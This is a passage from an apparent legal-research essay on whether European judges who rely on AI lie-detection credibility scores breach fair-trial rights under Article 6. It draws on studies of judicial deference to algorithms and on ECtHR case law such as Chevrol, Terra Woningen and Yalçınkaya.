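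*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides further evidence of this. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in how many defendants misbehaved. The judges had presumably learned nothing new about the software in those weeks. European judges seldom face partisan elections, but a judge who expects an appeal or hostile press coverage might also find it safer to follow the score.

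The source of a recommendation can also matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Later research on British courts found that a simple rule with very few factors predicted bail decisions best. A prosecution score that summarises a witness in one number would easily fit this way of working. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring and neglected base rates, so judges may well mistake a tool's accuracy for the chance that a witness lied.

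*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with real judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Two groups had access to JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for legal research and drafting, and one of these was also trained to use it. The judges with this training used the assistant about four times as much as those with access but only general training. Districts with more of them resolved more cases, with no sign of a rise in appeals. Training can therefore change how much judges use a tool, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would defer to a credibility score, because they mainly asked about legal concepts and sought help with writing. The training also moved them away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to check, and a credibility score is even harder to check.

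### How far the substitutes carry over

By December 2026, three broad searches had found no study in which judges received a credibility score on live testimony, though they could have missed a small or unpublished one. Each available substitute for such a study supports only part of an answer.

The online experiments used the relevant kind of software, but the participants' task differed from a judge's. They saw a few written sentences from a stranger, with no camera footage, no earlier statement to the police and nobody to question. With nothing else to rely on, they should have been influenced more by the score than a judge would be in a full trial. On the other hand, no superior court could review their decisions and they did not have to write reasons, so they had less cause to use the score to justify themselves. These experiments are good evidence that choice and stated accuracy affect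 reliance on the score, but the percentages would probably be different in a courtroom.

The bail research studied real judges whose decisions had real consequences, but the gradual loss of interest in risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia may not happen with credibility scores. A bail judge sometimes finds out that a released defendant has disappeared, and can learn from this that the score was wrong or that ignoring it was a mistake. A trial judge who disbelieves the passenger will almost never find out whether she was telling the truth. Risk tools also use recorded facts such as previous convictions, and a bail judge often has information that the tools lack. Lie-detection software that analyses a witness's face and voice uses much the same material as the judge, so it is harder for the judge to tell when the software has missed something.

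A closer comparison would be the German practice of appointing a psychologist to advise on credibility, because the expert answers nearly the same question as the software. It would be useful to know how often courts accept these opinions, but the rate would be hard to interpret. A court might accept an opinion because it fits the other evidence or because the court trusts the expert, as the trial court in Ansbach did. For a European example of risk scores, researchers could look to Catalonia, where prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Staff there see the scores before a judge does, so a study would have to separate the score's influence on the judge from the staff's.

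### Following a score without assessing it

Suppose two judges read the score of −34 and disbelieve the passenger. One checked her police interview and would have disbelieved her without the score. The other read no further than the score, and only this judge deferred to it.

Researchers often can't tell whether a judge relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently, because they count agreement. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes clear that this overstates reliance, because a judge who never looked at the recommendation would still agree with it some of the time.

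The Dane County figures give an idea of the size of the error. Let *f* be the share of cases in which judges simply follow the tool, and let *a* be how often they would have agreed with it anyway:

agreement = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

If judges agree with the tool in 75.5% of cases when they see its recommendation and in 69.9% when they don't (*a*), then *f*, the share of cases in which they follow it, is about 19%. Given the trial's margin of error, *f* could be between about 6% and 32%. The formula is crude because it assumes that judges are equally likely to follow the tool whether or not they already agree with it. But it shows that judges can agree with a tool in three-quarters of cases while following it in only a fifth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that matches the figure in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data for judges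 who had not seen it.

Even the 19% measures influence rather than deference, because a recommendation might have prompted some judges to reread the file and change their minds for good reasons. To detect deference, researchers need to know whether the judge checked the score against anything else.

Researchers could test whether judges weigh the score or defer to it by varying the rest of the evidence. Judges would read a mock file on the driver's case, half of them with the score of −34 and half without. One version of the file would include footage from two cameras showing a green light, and another would have no footage. When the cameras support the passenger, a judge who weighs the score should hardly ever disbelieve her because of it, since a weak tool can barely change a low suspicion. If the score led to as many extra findings of dishonesty with the footage as without it, the judges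 would be deferring. Varying the tool's stated accuracy would be a similar test. Loconte and colleagues' participants relied more on the 89% model than on the 54% model, so at least some of them were not following blindly.

It would also help to record each judge's view of the witness before and after the score appears, although judges who have recorded a first view may then be less willing to change it. Written judgments are weaker evidence because judges may give reasons that did not affect their decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on American trademark cases in which federal courts listed up to thirteen factors, but only two seemed to affect the result.

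Public reaction is unlikely to reveal a judge's deference to the score either. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people, who rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. The public might therefore see a judge who adopts the score after a brief look as being as fair as one who has studied the whole file.

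Mistakes in the score provide the clearest test of whether judges follow it, because a judge who checks the score should catch some of them. Albright describes an example from American sentencing guidelines. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, the wrong figure still affected the sentence the judge imposed, even though the judge could have recalculated the recommendation from the case file. Software vendors sometimes correct faults in their products. If a court had used scores from a faulty version, researchers could recalculate them and see whether the judges had followed the errors.

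## Can a judge adopt the score as the finding on credibility?

A judge probably cannot adopt the score if it replaces the judge's own assessment of whether the witness is honest. Relying on the score is much easier to defend if the judge weighs it with the other evidence and finds it persuasive. Both conclusions rest on analogy, because the Strasbourg Court does not appear to have ruled on a machine credibility score.

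In January 2025 Judge Saadet Yüksel told a seminar of senior European judges that the European Court of Human Rights had "not yet heard a case directly related to artificial intelligence and human rights". Her speech is in the Court's published proceedings, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Court had already decided Glukhin v. Russia (2023), in which the authorities used facial recognition to identify a lone protester, but that case concerned private life and free expression, not the fairness of a trial. The Court's case-law page has a list of selected criminal cases up to November 2026, and none of the fifty newest entries mentions AI or lie detection. The list omits civil cases and many minor decisions, so a ruling could exist elsewhere.

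### Courts that let someone else decide

Article 6 gives people the right to a "tribunal". Under settled case law, a body is a tribunal only if it has full jurisdiction, meaning the power to examine for itself every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute. In three civil cases, the Strasbourg Court found a breach because a national court had left a decisive question to a government authority.

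Pierre Beaumartin and his two sisters owned almost all of a French company, which owned nearly all of a Moroccan company with a large farm. Morocco nationalised the farm in 1973 and later agreed to pay France a lump sum to share out among the French owners. A French committee compensated the family for the ten Moroccan shares they held directly, but not for the 5,959 they held through the French company. The family went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which found the agreement unclear and asked the foreign minister what it meant. He replied that it did not cover indirect owners. The Conseil d'État considered itself bound by his answer and dismissed the claim. In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), the Strasbourg Court held that the family had not had a hearing before an independent tribunal with full jurisdiction.

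*Terra Woningen B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1996) concerned the rent of a third-floor flat near Rotterdam, on land built up with polluted harbour silt. Under Dutch rules, the rent fell to the legal minimum if an official inspection had shown that soil pollution seriously endangered public health or the environment. The provincial authority had decided that the site needed cleaning. The landlord argued that the inspectors had not concluded that the pollution would noticeably harm anyone's health, and that the flat had no garden. The district court refused to look into this. It held that the authority's decision necessarily implied a serious danger, and it reduced the rent from the agreed 790 guilders a month to about 400. By five votes to four, the Strasbourg Court found that the district court had "deprived itself of jurisdiction to examine facts which were crucial" to the dispute.

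Of these cases, *Chevrol v. France* (2003) is the most similar to one involving a credibility score, because the disputed question was mainly factual. Chevrol, a French national, had qualified as a doctor in Algeria and wanted to practise in France. A 1962 agreement made Algerian diplomas automatically valid there, but under the French constitution a treaty overrides ordinary legislation only if the other country applies it too. The Conseil d'État asked the foreign ministry whether Algeria did, and the ministry said no. Chevrol then produced statements from Algerian authorities that they recognised French medical degrees. The Conseil d'État did not consider them, because it thought courts should not assess how another state applied a treaty. The Strasbourg Court found a breach by six votes to one.

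In Chevrol, the French government argued that a minister has better information than a court could gather, answers quickly, and spares people conflicting rulings from different judges. Similar arguments can be made for lie-detection software. The Strasbourg Court agreed that judges might need to consult the ministry, but objected that the Conseil d'État had to accept the answer without criticising it or letting the parties discuss it, and had ignored evidence pointing the other way. The Court was dealing with a minister, so extending its reasoning to software is an inference. If it does extend, high accuracy would be a good reason to consult a tool, but would not excuse a judge from looking at evidence that contradicts the score.

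Applying these civil cases to the driver's criminal trial is a smaller step, because the same sentence of Article 6 guarantees a tribunal in both kinds of case and the Court is generally stricter in criminal ones.

The French government also argued that the Conseil d'État had exercised full jurisdiction over every other point in Chevrol's case. The argument failed because the minister's answer had decided the outcome. A judge who weighs the camera footage and the cyclist's account but leaves the passenger's honesty to the software would have the same problem if the verdict depended on the passenger's evidence. The objection would be weak if that evidence hardly mattered.

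The driver would probably not have to prove that the score was wrong. In Terra Woningen, the Strasbourg Court found a breach even though it agreed that it was far from clear whether the district court would have reached a different result by examining the pollution itself. Because of that uncertainty, it refused to compensate the landlord for lost rent.

### A judge who is free to disagree but never does

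A law requiring judges to accept the score would be very hard to reconcile with these cases. More probably, the law would leave judges free to reject the score, and some would follow it anyway.

Terra Woningen offers some guidance, because Dutch law did not clearly require the district court to accept the authority's view. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, had also found a breach, by twelve votes to one. Trechsel (1995), in *Terra Woningen B.V. v. the Netherlands, Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, called it "uncontested that the judge was not bound". In his view, there was only a mistake about Dutch law, which the Commission had no power to correct. If he was right about Dutch law, the majority found a breach even though the judge had been legally free to reject the authority's view.

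In Chevrol, too, the Strasbourg Court said that the Conseil d'État had "voluntarily" deprived itself of the power to examine evidence. It also said that a tribunal must have "accepted" sufficient jurisdiction, so formally having the power to examine evidence is not enough.

The case law does not settle what happens if a judge knows that he or she may reject the score but never does, whether from habit, caution or lack of time. The judges in Chevrol and Terra Woningen believed that the question was not theirs to examine. A judge who sees no need to examine it makes a different mistake, but the effect on the driver is the same, because nobody with the power to decide has considered whether his passenger is honest. The Court's reasoning should therefore cover both situations.

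Proving this kind of deference would be harder. The French and Dutch courts wrote that they would not question the authority's view, but a judge who quietly defers leaves no such admission. A long record of agreement with the software would not be enough, because the bail research shows that judges often agree with a tool whose output they have not seen. The Strasbourg Court would also be examining a single trial rather than the judge's whole record.

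One can argue against this that a score is evidence, not a command. French law gave the minister the last word, while a software report has no such authority. Judges routinely follow strong evidence without giving up jurisdiction, for example when they convict every driver whose laboratory test shows a blood-alcohol level over the limit. Free evaluation of evidence allows a judge to find one item decisive. Chevrol herself argued that a court could consult the minister much as it consults an expert, provided that it assessed the reply. The Court did not take up her comparison, so its judgment is not a ruling on expert evidence.

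Judge Martens made a related argument in his dissent in Terra Woningen, which three other judges joined. He wrote that Article 6 does not oblige a court to decide every issue a party raises. He pointed to another Dutch rule, which cut the rent to the minimum if a gas company would no longer supply a flat because its pipes were dangerous. In his view, a judge applying that rule would need to know only whether the company had refused, not whether it was right about the pipes. Martens thought the district court had likewise read the rule before it as depending on the authority's decision, which made the actual danger from the pollution irrelevant.

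His argument is much weaker for credibility. A legislature can sensibly make rent depend on a gas company's decision, but a driver's guilt depends on the colour of the light. The passenger's honesty matters because it helps the judge find out what colour the light was, and the software's score for her cannot replace that question.

Evidence does not dictate a judge's finding, so a judge who relies on the score can still decide independently. But the judge must have examined the score and found it strong, rather than assumed that it is. Courts have good reasons to accept blood tests routinely, and no credibility tool comes close to offering the same reasons. Laboratories have long experience with blood tests, the defence can often have a sample tested again, and the test directly measures what the law prohibits.

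Even a perfectly accurate score could not be the whole finding on credibility, because honest witnesses can be mistaken. If the judge adopted "truthful" as the finding on the cyclist's claim that the light was red, the judge would never examine whether the cyclist had looked at the right signal. This could harm the driver as much as falsely accusing his passenger of lying.

A judge might also use the score only to break a tie. If the judge thinks the passenger is as likely to be lying as honest, a flag from the imaginary 67% tool raises the chance of a lie to 67%. The judge is still weighing evidence, so this raises no problem of full jurisdiction. But the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, a guide to AI in the administration of justice, points out that the prosecution has the burden of proof and that any doubt should benefit the accused. Even after the flag, there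 is a one in three chance that the passenger is honest, which should leave the judge with a reasonable doubt about the driver's guilt if the rest of the case is close.

### Hearing the witness in person

Immediacy is the principle that the judge who decides a case should have heard the important witnesses in person. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the European Court of Human Rights for the 2025 seminar, justifies the principle on the ground that what a court observes about a witness's demeanour and credibility may have important consequences for the accused. If the judges change after an important witness has testified, the new judges should therefore normally hear that witness again.

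In Cutean v. Romania (2014), none of the judges who had first heard the accused and the witnesses stayed until the end of the trial. The Strasbourg Court found a breach and held that written transcripts could not make up for the change of judges. It also found a breach in Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia (2017), where one judge convicted two people but judges who had taken no part in the trial wrote the reasons.

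Júlíus Þór Sigurþórsson v. Iceland (2019) concerned an accused person rather than a witness. The trial court heard the accused, who was charged with price-fixing, and acquitted him. The Icelandic Supreme Court then convicted him without hearing him and sentenced him to nine months in prison. The main evidence was a recorded telephone call, which the Supreme Court judges could study. The Strasbourg Court still found a breach, because a court that decides guilt afresh must directly assess what the accused says in person if he denies the offence.

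The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly considered cases in which courts did not hear evidence directly. According to its case-law page, Miron v. Romania (2024) concerned a conviction by courts that had not directly examined certain witness testimony. In Orhan Şahin v. Türkiye (2024), the court that ultimately convicted the accused had not heard the witness on whose statements it mainly relied. Anna Maria Ciccone v. Italy (2025) raised a similar complaint about an Italian appeal court that overturned an acquittal after refusing to summon experts whose oral evidence was decisive for its decision. That case could matter to a defendant who wants an appeal court to question the expert behind a score.

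Some uses of a credibility score would clearly raise the same problem. A court might decide not to call the passenger because software had already rated her police interview. Or the trial judge might believe her and acquit the driver, and an appeal court might then run the recording of her testimony through the software, disbelieve her and convict without hearing anyone again. The second example would closely resemble the Icelandic case. Software makes it more tempting to skip a new hearing, because it gives appeal judges what looks like a fresh assessment of the witness.

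The result is less clear if the judge watched the passenger testify and then relied on the software. Read literally, the principle is satisfied, since the same person heard her and decided the case. Its purpose suggests otherwise, because the judge's presence is supposed to influence the decision, and it cannot if the judge takes the answer from a report.

The Slovenian case supports this view to some extent. The judge who had heard the evidence announced the verdicts, but this was not enough when people who had not been present supplied the reasons. In Iancu v. Romania (2021), by contrast, a court president signed a judgment for a judge who had retired, and the Strasbourg Court found no breach. It stressed that the judges who adopted the judgment had analysed the evidence directly. In both cases the Court considered who had done the thinking as well as who was formally responsible.

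Still, the claim that a judge can breach immediacy while sitting in the courtroom is an inference, because the cases concern judges who were absent or did not hear someone again. The principle also allows exceptions, and in Iancu the Court left open whether immediacy was relevant. A complaint about a judge who was present throughout would be stronger if it relied on full jurisdiction.

Immediacy also does not require a judge to decide by demeanour, which would be a poor rule because demeanour reveals little. A judge who is present can ask the passenger where she was looking when the light changed and follow up if the answer is vague. These questions test her evidence even if the judge learns nothing from her face.

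### Pressure from suppliers and institutions

Settled law requires a tribunal to be independent of the executive and of the parties. How this rule applies to software depends on who supplies the tool and how the judge uses it.

If the prosecution supplies the score, the judge can treat it like any other prosecution evidence. Prosecutors routinely submit expert reports without threatening the judge's independence. Deferring to the score would threaten that independence, because a score supplied by one party would then decide a question the parties dispute.

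A justice ministry that installs the tool in every courtroom could have more influence. In the earlier example with 100 truthful statements, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised false accusations from 25 to 45. A ministry could make that change in the settings without asking parliament to amend a law. If judges treated the label "deceptive" as final, officials would in effect be deciding how readily courts disbelieve witnesses. This is close to Beaumartin, where the Strasbourg Court found a breach even though it did not accept that the minister had been the family's opponent in the way they claimed. A ministry's influence could therefore be a problem even in cases where it has no stake.

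A private developer is usually neither part of the executive nor a party to the case. The Court has not presented those two as a complete list, so it could also require independence from a company whose software effectively decides cases. This is the most speculative step in the argument, but there would be some reason for it, since a company that sells mainly to police forces has an interest in making a product that police officers like.

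Impartiality is a separate requirement. Its subjective element concerns a judge's personal bias, and its objective element concerns whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about its impartiality. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence*, applies both to AI assistants in court, though not specifically to lie detectors. Training data and the people who label it can bias software, but a party would find this very hard to prove. She therefore thinks the objective element may be more useful. The parties may have legitimate doubts if they do not know what part the software played, if nobody supervises it properly, or if the judge relies on it too heavily.

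In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score in sentencing because judges remained free to disregard it. Stolper replies that this freedom does not in itself guarantee impartiality. A judge may feel bound to follow the software if the court encourages its use, and a judge with a heavy workload may have no time to check it. In her view, a rule requiring judges to follow the output or justify departing from it could significantly undermine their independence, but assistance from software does not by itself make a court partial.

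Her objection to a duty to justify departures from the score needs some qualification. Judges already have to answer arguments that could decide the case, so a judge who rejects an important score may have to explain why anyway. The danger is a duty to explain only disagreement, because agreeing then takes less work. Agreeing also lets the judge shift some of the blame for a mistake to the score, as Albright suggested about bail recommendations in Kentucky.

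The Council of Europe guide also describes pressure on judges that does not come from any rule. Judges may overlook bias in software because people generally think of mathematics as neutral, and heavy reliance on AI could standardise their decisions. The guide also warns about judges who depend on a popular vote, which in Europe may apply to cantonal judges in Switzerland. These concerns are hypothetical, since the guide notes that judges in European criminal trials very rarely use predictive tools.

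Vytautas Mizaras, a judge at Lithuania's Constitutional Court, spoke at the Strasbourg seminar in January 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to a Fair Trial*, Mizaras (2025) said that a judge must avoid "blindly deferring to an AI system's output". For him, the critical question was whether judges would have the strength to challenge a result when justice demanded it. But he also thought AI could to some extent preserve guarantees such as independence and impartiality, and he saw less serious objections to AI that assists judges than to AI that decides cases alone.

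The assistants Mizaras had in mind search for legal arguments or draft judgments. A judge can check a legal argument by reading the case it cites, but has no comparable source for checking a score of −34. Mizaras's relative optimism about assistants therefore does not easily extend to lie detectors. The speech, the guide and Stolper's article have no legal force, but all three treat the danger as arising from how the judge uses the software, not from its mere presence.

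### Which facts would show an independent assessment?

A judge's thoughts are private, and in many countries so are the deliberations. Anyone checking for deference has to work from the court's rules, the record of the hearing, the judge's decisions on the parties' requests, and the judgment. In the passenger's case, these might provide the following signs:

| Question | Sign of an independent assessment | Sign that the score decided |
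|---|---|---|
| Could the judge disagree freely? | The court treats agreement and disagreement alike | Only disagreement needs approval or an explanation |
| Did the judge hear the witness on the disputed point? | The judge asked where she was looking when the light changed | The judge asked nothing, or used only her scored police interview |
| Did the judge consider evidence against the score? | The judge watched footage that might support her | The judge refused to watch it because the software had rated her |
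| Did the judge ask what the score could prove? | The judge obtained both error rates and asked who took part in the tests | The judge took "deceptive" at face value |
| Did the judge consider an honest mistake? | The judge asked whether she might have seen another lane's signal | The judge treated the label as showing the colour of the light |
| What supports the finding apart from the score? | Her account had changed, or footage contradicted it | Nothing |

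Refusing to consider evidence against the score is the most serious sign that the judge did not decide independently, because the French and Dutch courts did much the same when they declined to question an official's answer. Failing to ask about error rates is less serious if the judge gave the score hardly any weight.

The last question is useful but too strict to settle the matter alone. Evidence that deserves some weight will occasionally decide a close case, and without it the finding would be different. But if only the score supports the finding, the judge should at least be able to point to the inquiry that justified relying on the score.

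Other facts are weak evidence that the judge assessed credibility independently. A judge can write "I have made my own assessment" without having made one, and disagreeing with the software in ten other cases doesn't show that the judge examined the score in this one.

Suppose the judge reads the score of −34 and then hears the passenger. She says she looked up from her phone when the car slowed down, although she told the police she had been looking at the phone until the crash. The judge asks her about the difference and gets no clear answer. The developer's expert admits that the tool wrongly flags 45% of honest people, so the judge gives the score almost no weight and disbelieves her because her account has changed. The judge has assessed her credibility independently, even though the software reached the same result.

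Suppose the defence had also offered footage from a second camera, and the judge had refused to watch it because the software had already assessed the passenger's honesty. The judge would still have heard the passenger and asked sensible questions. But the refusal would be very close to how the Conseil d'État treated Chevrol's statements from Algeria, and the driver would have a strong argument that no tribunal with full jurisdiction had decided his case.

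## What must the parties be able to see and challenge?

Faults in a score are more likely to be found if somebody has a reason to look for them, as the driver's lawyer does here. Article 6 protects the lawyer's chance to do so in two ways. It requires adversarial proceedings, in which each side can learn about the other's evidence and arguments and comment on them. It also requires equality of arms, which means that neither side has to present its case at a substantial disadvantage to the other. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024), equality of arms applies in both criminal and civil cases.

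A trial can respect one of these guarantees and breach the other. If the judge consults the software without telling anyone, the driver and the prosecutor are treated equally, but neither can comment on the result. If the prosecutor can rerun the software at will while the driver gets only a printout, both can comment, but the driver is at a disadvantage.

In criminal cases, the prosecution must also disclose all the material evidence the authorities hold for or against the accused. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Strasbourg Court repeated that this duty covers anything potentially relevant, including material that the authorities never examined or that they considered irrelevant. So if the police ran the passenger's interview through three programs and two rated her as truthful, the prosecution should disclose all three results to the driver.

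### What the defence would need

| Item | What the driver's lawyer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice that software assessed the passenger | Object to the score and ask for everything below |
| The recording or transcript that the software analysed | Look for bad lighting, missing passages or an interpreter's wording |
| The software version and its settings | Check whether the published tests used the same version |
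| Both error rates and a description of the tests | Work out how much a flag proves, and ask whether the people tested resembled her |
| The exact score and the threshold | Show that a different setting would have labelled her truthful |
| The training data, or a detailed description of them | Look for shortcuts, such as the speaker's sex or the background of the video |
| Access to the software, or a copy of the recording for another expert | Run a rival analysis |

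The Strasbourg Court has not drawn up a list like this for lie-detection software, and the driver has a stronger claim to some items than to others. He needs notice before he can ask for anything else. The score means little without the error rates and the threshold, which are only a few numbers.

Training data would be the hardest to obtain. The duty of disclosure covers material in the authorities' possession, but a private developer usually holds the recordings used to train the tool. A police force could solve this by making it a condition of purchase that the developer open its data to an expert approved by the court. Otherwise the defence may have to argue that the court should give the score no weight because nobody can check what the model learned.

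If the police scored only the driver's passenger, the driver's lawyer could also ask them to run the cyclist's statement through the same version of the software with the same threshold. This is risky, because a "truthful" rating would help the prosecution. The lawyer could also ask for the scores on things the passenger said that are certainly true, such as her answers about her job. If the software flagged those as deceptive too, the judge would have good reason to distrust it.

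### Commenting before the expert has finished

The timing of the defence's comments can matter too. In Mantovanelli v. France (1997), a couple sued a hospital in Nancy over the death of their 20-year-old daughter after a series of operations, blaming the anaesthetic halothane. The court appointed an expert, who interviewed hospital staff without inviting the parents or their lawyer. The parents received his report and could criticise it in court, but the Strasbourg Court was not convinced that this gave them a real opportunity to comment effectively, and found a breach.

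The expert had answered the question the judges had to decide, in a technical field they did not know. His report did not bind them, but it was likely to have a preponderant influence on how they assessed the facts.

A report on the passenger's honesty would also cover a question that the judge has to decide, and few judges could check the software's calculations. A prosecutor might reply that a score is less likely to dominate because judges know how to assess witnesses but know little about anaesthetics. That is fair if the judge has other evidence about the passenger and uses it. If the score is likely to dominate, the driver's lawyer should have a say before anyone runs the analysis, for instance on which part of the interview to use and where to set the threshold. Once a report has labelled the passenger deceptive, objecting to the threshold can look like an attempt to escape the result.

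### A conviction based on a messaging app

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in the Turkish city of Kayseri, lost his job after the attempted coup of July 2016. A court later convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, the network that the authorities blamed for the coup attempt. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He told the police he had never heard of it.

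Turkey's intelligence agency obtained the data from ByLock's server in Lithuania in early 2016 but did not give prosecutors the raw data until December. By then the authorities had used information from the server to arrest suspects, including Yalçınkaya.

The defence could read every ByLock report in the case file but not the data behind them. Yalçınkaya asked the courts to add the raw data to the file and have independent experts examine them, but they answered neither request. The appeal court asked the police for the content of his messages and the names of his contacts but gave judgment before they arrived, and they reached the file only after his conviction had become final. Turkey's Court of Cassation said this had not affected the outcome. The Strasbourg Court objected that the Court of Cassation had considered only the outcome and not whether the procedure was fair.

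The Turkish courts also left several of his arguments unanswered:

- The intelligence agency had issued lists of ByLock users that were inconsistent with one another.
- The number of downloads did not match the number of users whom the authorities identified and prosecuted.
- Nobody had explained how the agency had kept the data intact before handing them over.
- The courts assumed that only members of the organisation used ByLock, although for about two years anyone could download it from public app stores or websites. The agency's own report put the downloads from Google's store at more than 100,000.

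The Turkish government told the Strasbourg Court that releasing all the raw data would have exposed other users and created a security risk. The Court accepted that there may have been legitimate reasons for withholding the data. But the Turkish courts had never mentioned these reasons, so Yalçınkaya could not dispute them. The Court said that when the defence cannot test evidence itself, national courts must subject it to "the most searching scrutiny". It found that the Turkish courts had not done so and that the trial was unfair.

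The Court also acknowledged that the complexity of the technology may make it harder for judges to establish that untested electronic evidence is authentic, accurate and intact. A judge in that position depends even more on the defence's questions and has more reason to answer them.

The government also argued that Yalçınkaya could have questioned an expert appointed by the appeal court. The Strasbourg Court replied that this expert had studied only the reports and records already in the file, not the raw data. The driver would have a similar problem if he could question only the police officer who had uploaded the passenger's interview.

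The Court has since found the same violations in many other ByLock cases. *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025) covered 239 applications. The Turkish media-law association MLSA reported in *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases* (2025) that more than 4,000 similar rulings were expected.

### Using an app and telling a lie

Using ByLock leaves electronic traces. The Turkish appeal court compared the server data with internet and call records from Yalçınkaya's service providers, and the two matched. The Strasbourg Court therefore saw no sufficient reason to doubt that he had used the app. Nobody could check a credibility score this way, because there is no independent record of whether the passenger believed what she said.

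The Turkish courts also had to infer membership of a terrorist organisation, which requires knowledge and intent, from the defendant's use of an app. The Strasbourg Court found serious gaps in that inference about his state of mind. It made the same criticism in Yasak v. Türkiye, decided in May 2026. ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 3/26* (2026), a bulletin from an association of administrative courts, summarises that case as a conviction without any assessment of criminal intent. The Court found a breach of the rule against punishment without law, so the case does not directly govern the fairness of a trial. But a credibility score is also an inference about a person's state of mind, drawn from signs such as a pause or an averted gaze, and it deserves at least as much scrutiny.

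Other differences from Yalçınkaya favour the prosecution. The ByLock data concerned the applicant himself and might have included messages that helped clear him. The recordings used to train a lie detector show other people and contain nothing about the traffic light. They matter only as evidence of the software's reliability, so a court might accept a detailed summary of them. The ByLock evidence was also decisive for the conviction, while a score for one defence witness may matter much less.

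İ.Ç. v. Türkiye, a civil case decided on 13 January 2026, offers a closer parallel to a score given without supporting data. The advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom reports the facts in *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer's fair trial rights in ByLock*. A university in Ankara dismissed İ.Ç., a history lecturer, in August 2016. When he challenged his dismissal in court, the university explained that Turkey's Council of Higher Education had stated in letters that his name was on a list of ByLock users. He asked the judges to obtain the documents behind this claim, but they refused without giving a reason and upheld the dismissal.

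The Strasbourg Court found a breach because the employer and the government could rely on allegations whose basis İ.Ç. could not see. It also said the nature of the allegations called for particularly careful scrutiny. A civil court would make a similar mistake if it accepted a software program's rating of a witness as deceptive without asking for the recording or the error rates. The Court's *Article 6 Civil* page includes the İ.Ç. case, but none of the page's fifty newest entries, which run to late October 2026, concerns a credibility score.

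### When there is too much material to hand over

Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland (2019) concerned senior figures in a bank that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors had collected a vast amount of electronic data and used a search program called Clearwell to choose what went into the investigation file. The defendants complained that nobody had reviewed this selection and that they could not search the full collection with the same program.

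According to the Court's background paper on the ruling, prosecutors may sift a mass of data to keep the file manageable, but an important safeguard is to let the defence help set the criteria for what might be relevant. Refusing the defence further searches of documents that prosecutors had already tagged would also, in principle, raise a problem. The majority nevertheless found that the lack of access had not made this trial unfair overall. Judge Pavli, partly dissenting, would have found a breach on this point.

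The police might have several hours of video of the passenger, from the roadside, the police station and a second interview. If they choose four minutes for the software to analyse, their choice of passages could affect the score. Under the approach in Einarsson, the driver's lawyer should have a chance to influence that choice. The lawyer should also make specific requests, because the Court said in Yalçınkaya that an accused person may have to give specific reasons for seeking disclosure. A request for the error rate among people who testify through an interpreter is harder to refuse than a request for everything about the software.

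### An accusation that reached the court through an expert

In *W.S. v. Poland* (2007), a court sentenced a man to four years in prison for sexually abusing his very young daughter. A psychologist examined the girl twice, nine months apart. The girl gave no verbal account the first time. The second time, the psychologist used drawings and dolls, and concluded that the father had abused her. The psychologist had also advised that questioning the girl would harm her, and no police officer, prosecutor or judge ever questioned her. The trial court called the psychologist's opinions decisive.

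The Strasbourg Court found a breach by five votes to two. The father could challenge the psychologist's opinion, but nobody had recorded the sessions, so neither he nor the judges could see how she had worked with the girl. The Court suggested less invasive ways to test the girl's account, such as letting the defence put written questions or follow an interview by video link.

The Polish government argued that the two sides were equal because the prosecutor had not questioned the girl either, but the Court held that this was not enough. A prosecutor could therefore hardly defend a lie detector whose workings are secret by arguing that the police do not understand it either.

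Two other experts had also approved the psychologist's methods, but their approval did not make up for the missing recordings. Similarly, a good study of the software in general would not replace the video of the passenger's own interview, which would at least let the lawyer see whether she had looked away because somebody had opened the door.

### Who is the witness?

Article 6(3)(d) gives the accused the right to examine "witnesses against him". In W.S., the majority treated the girl as such a witness although she had never testified. Sir Nicolas Bratza agreed that the trial was unfair, but attributed the unfairness to the psychologist's evidence. He would have relied only on the general right to a fair hearing, which he thought required a recording that the father could use to test the psychologist's opinion.

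The driver's situation is different because the passenger is his own witness, whom he can question freely, and the accusation that she is lying comes from software. Gless notes that the right to examine witnesses applies to criminal cases involving AI, but calling the software a witness would not help the driver much, since he can't cross-examine it. A language model could answer his questions, but its answers would not reliably explain how it reached the score.

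He would do better to ask for the people behind the software. There is some support for this in Balsytė-Lideikienė v. Lithuania (2008), where the Strasbourg Court found a breach because a publisher could not question experts whose reports the national courts had used against her. Several people might have something useful to say about the passenger's score:

- The police officer who ran the analysis can explain which recording and settings he used.
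- The developer can explain the training, the tests and the known faults.
- The people who labelled the training clips can explain how they decided what counted as a lie.

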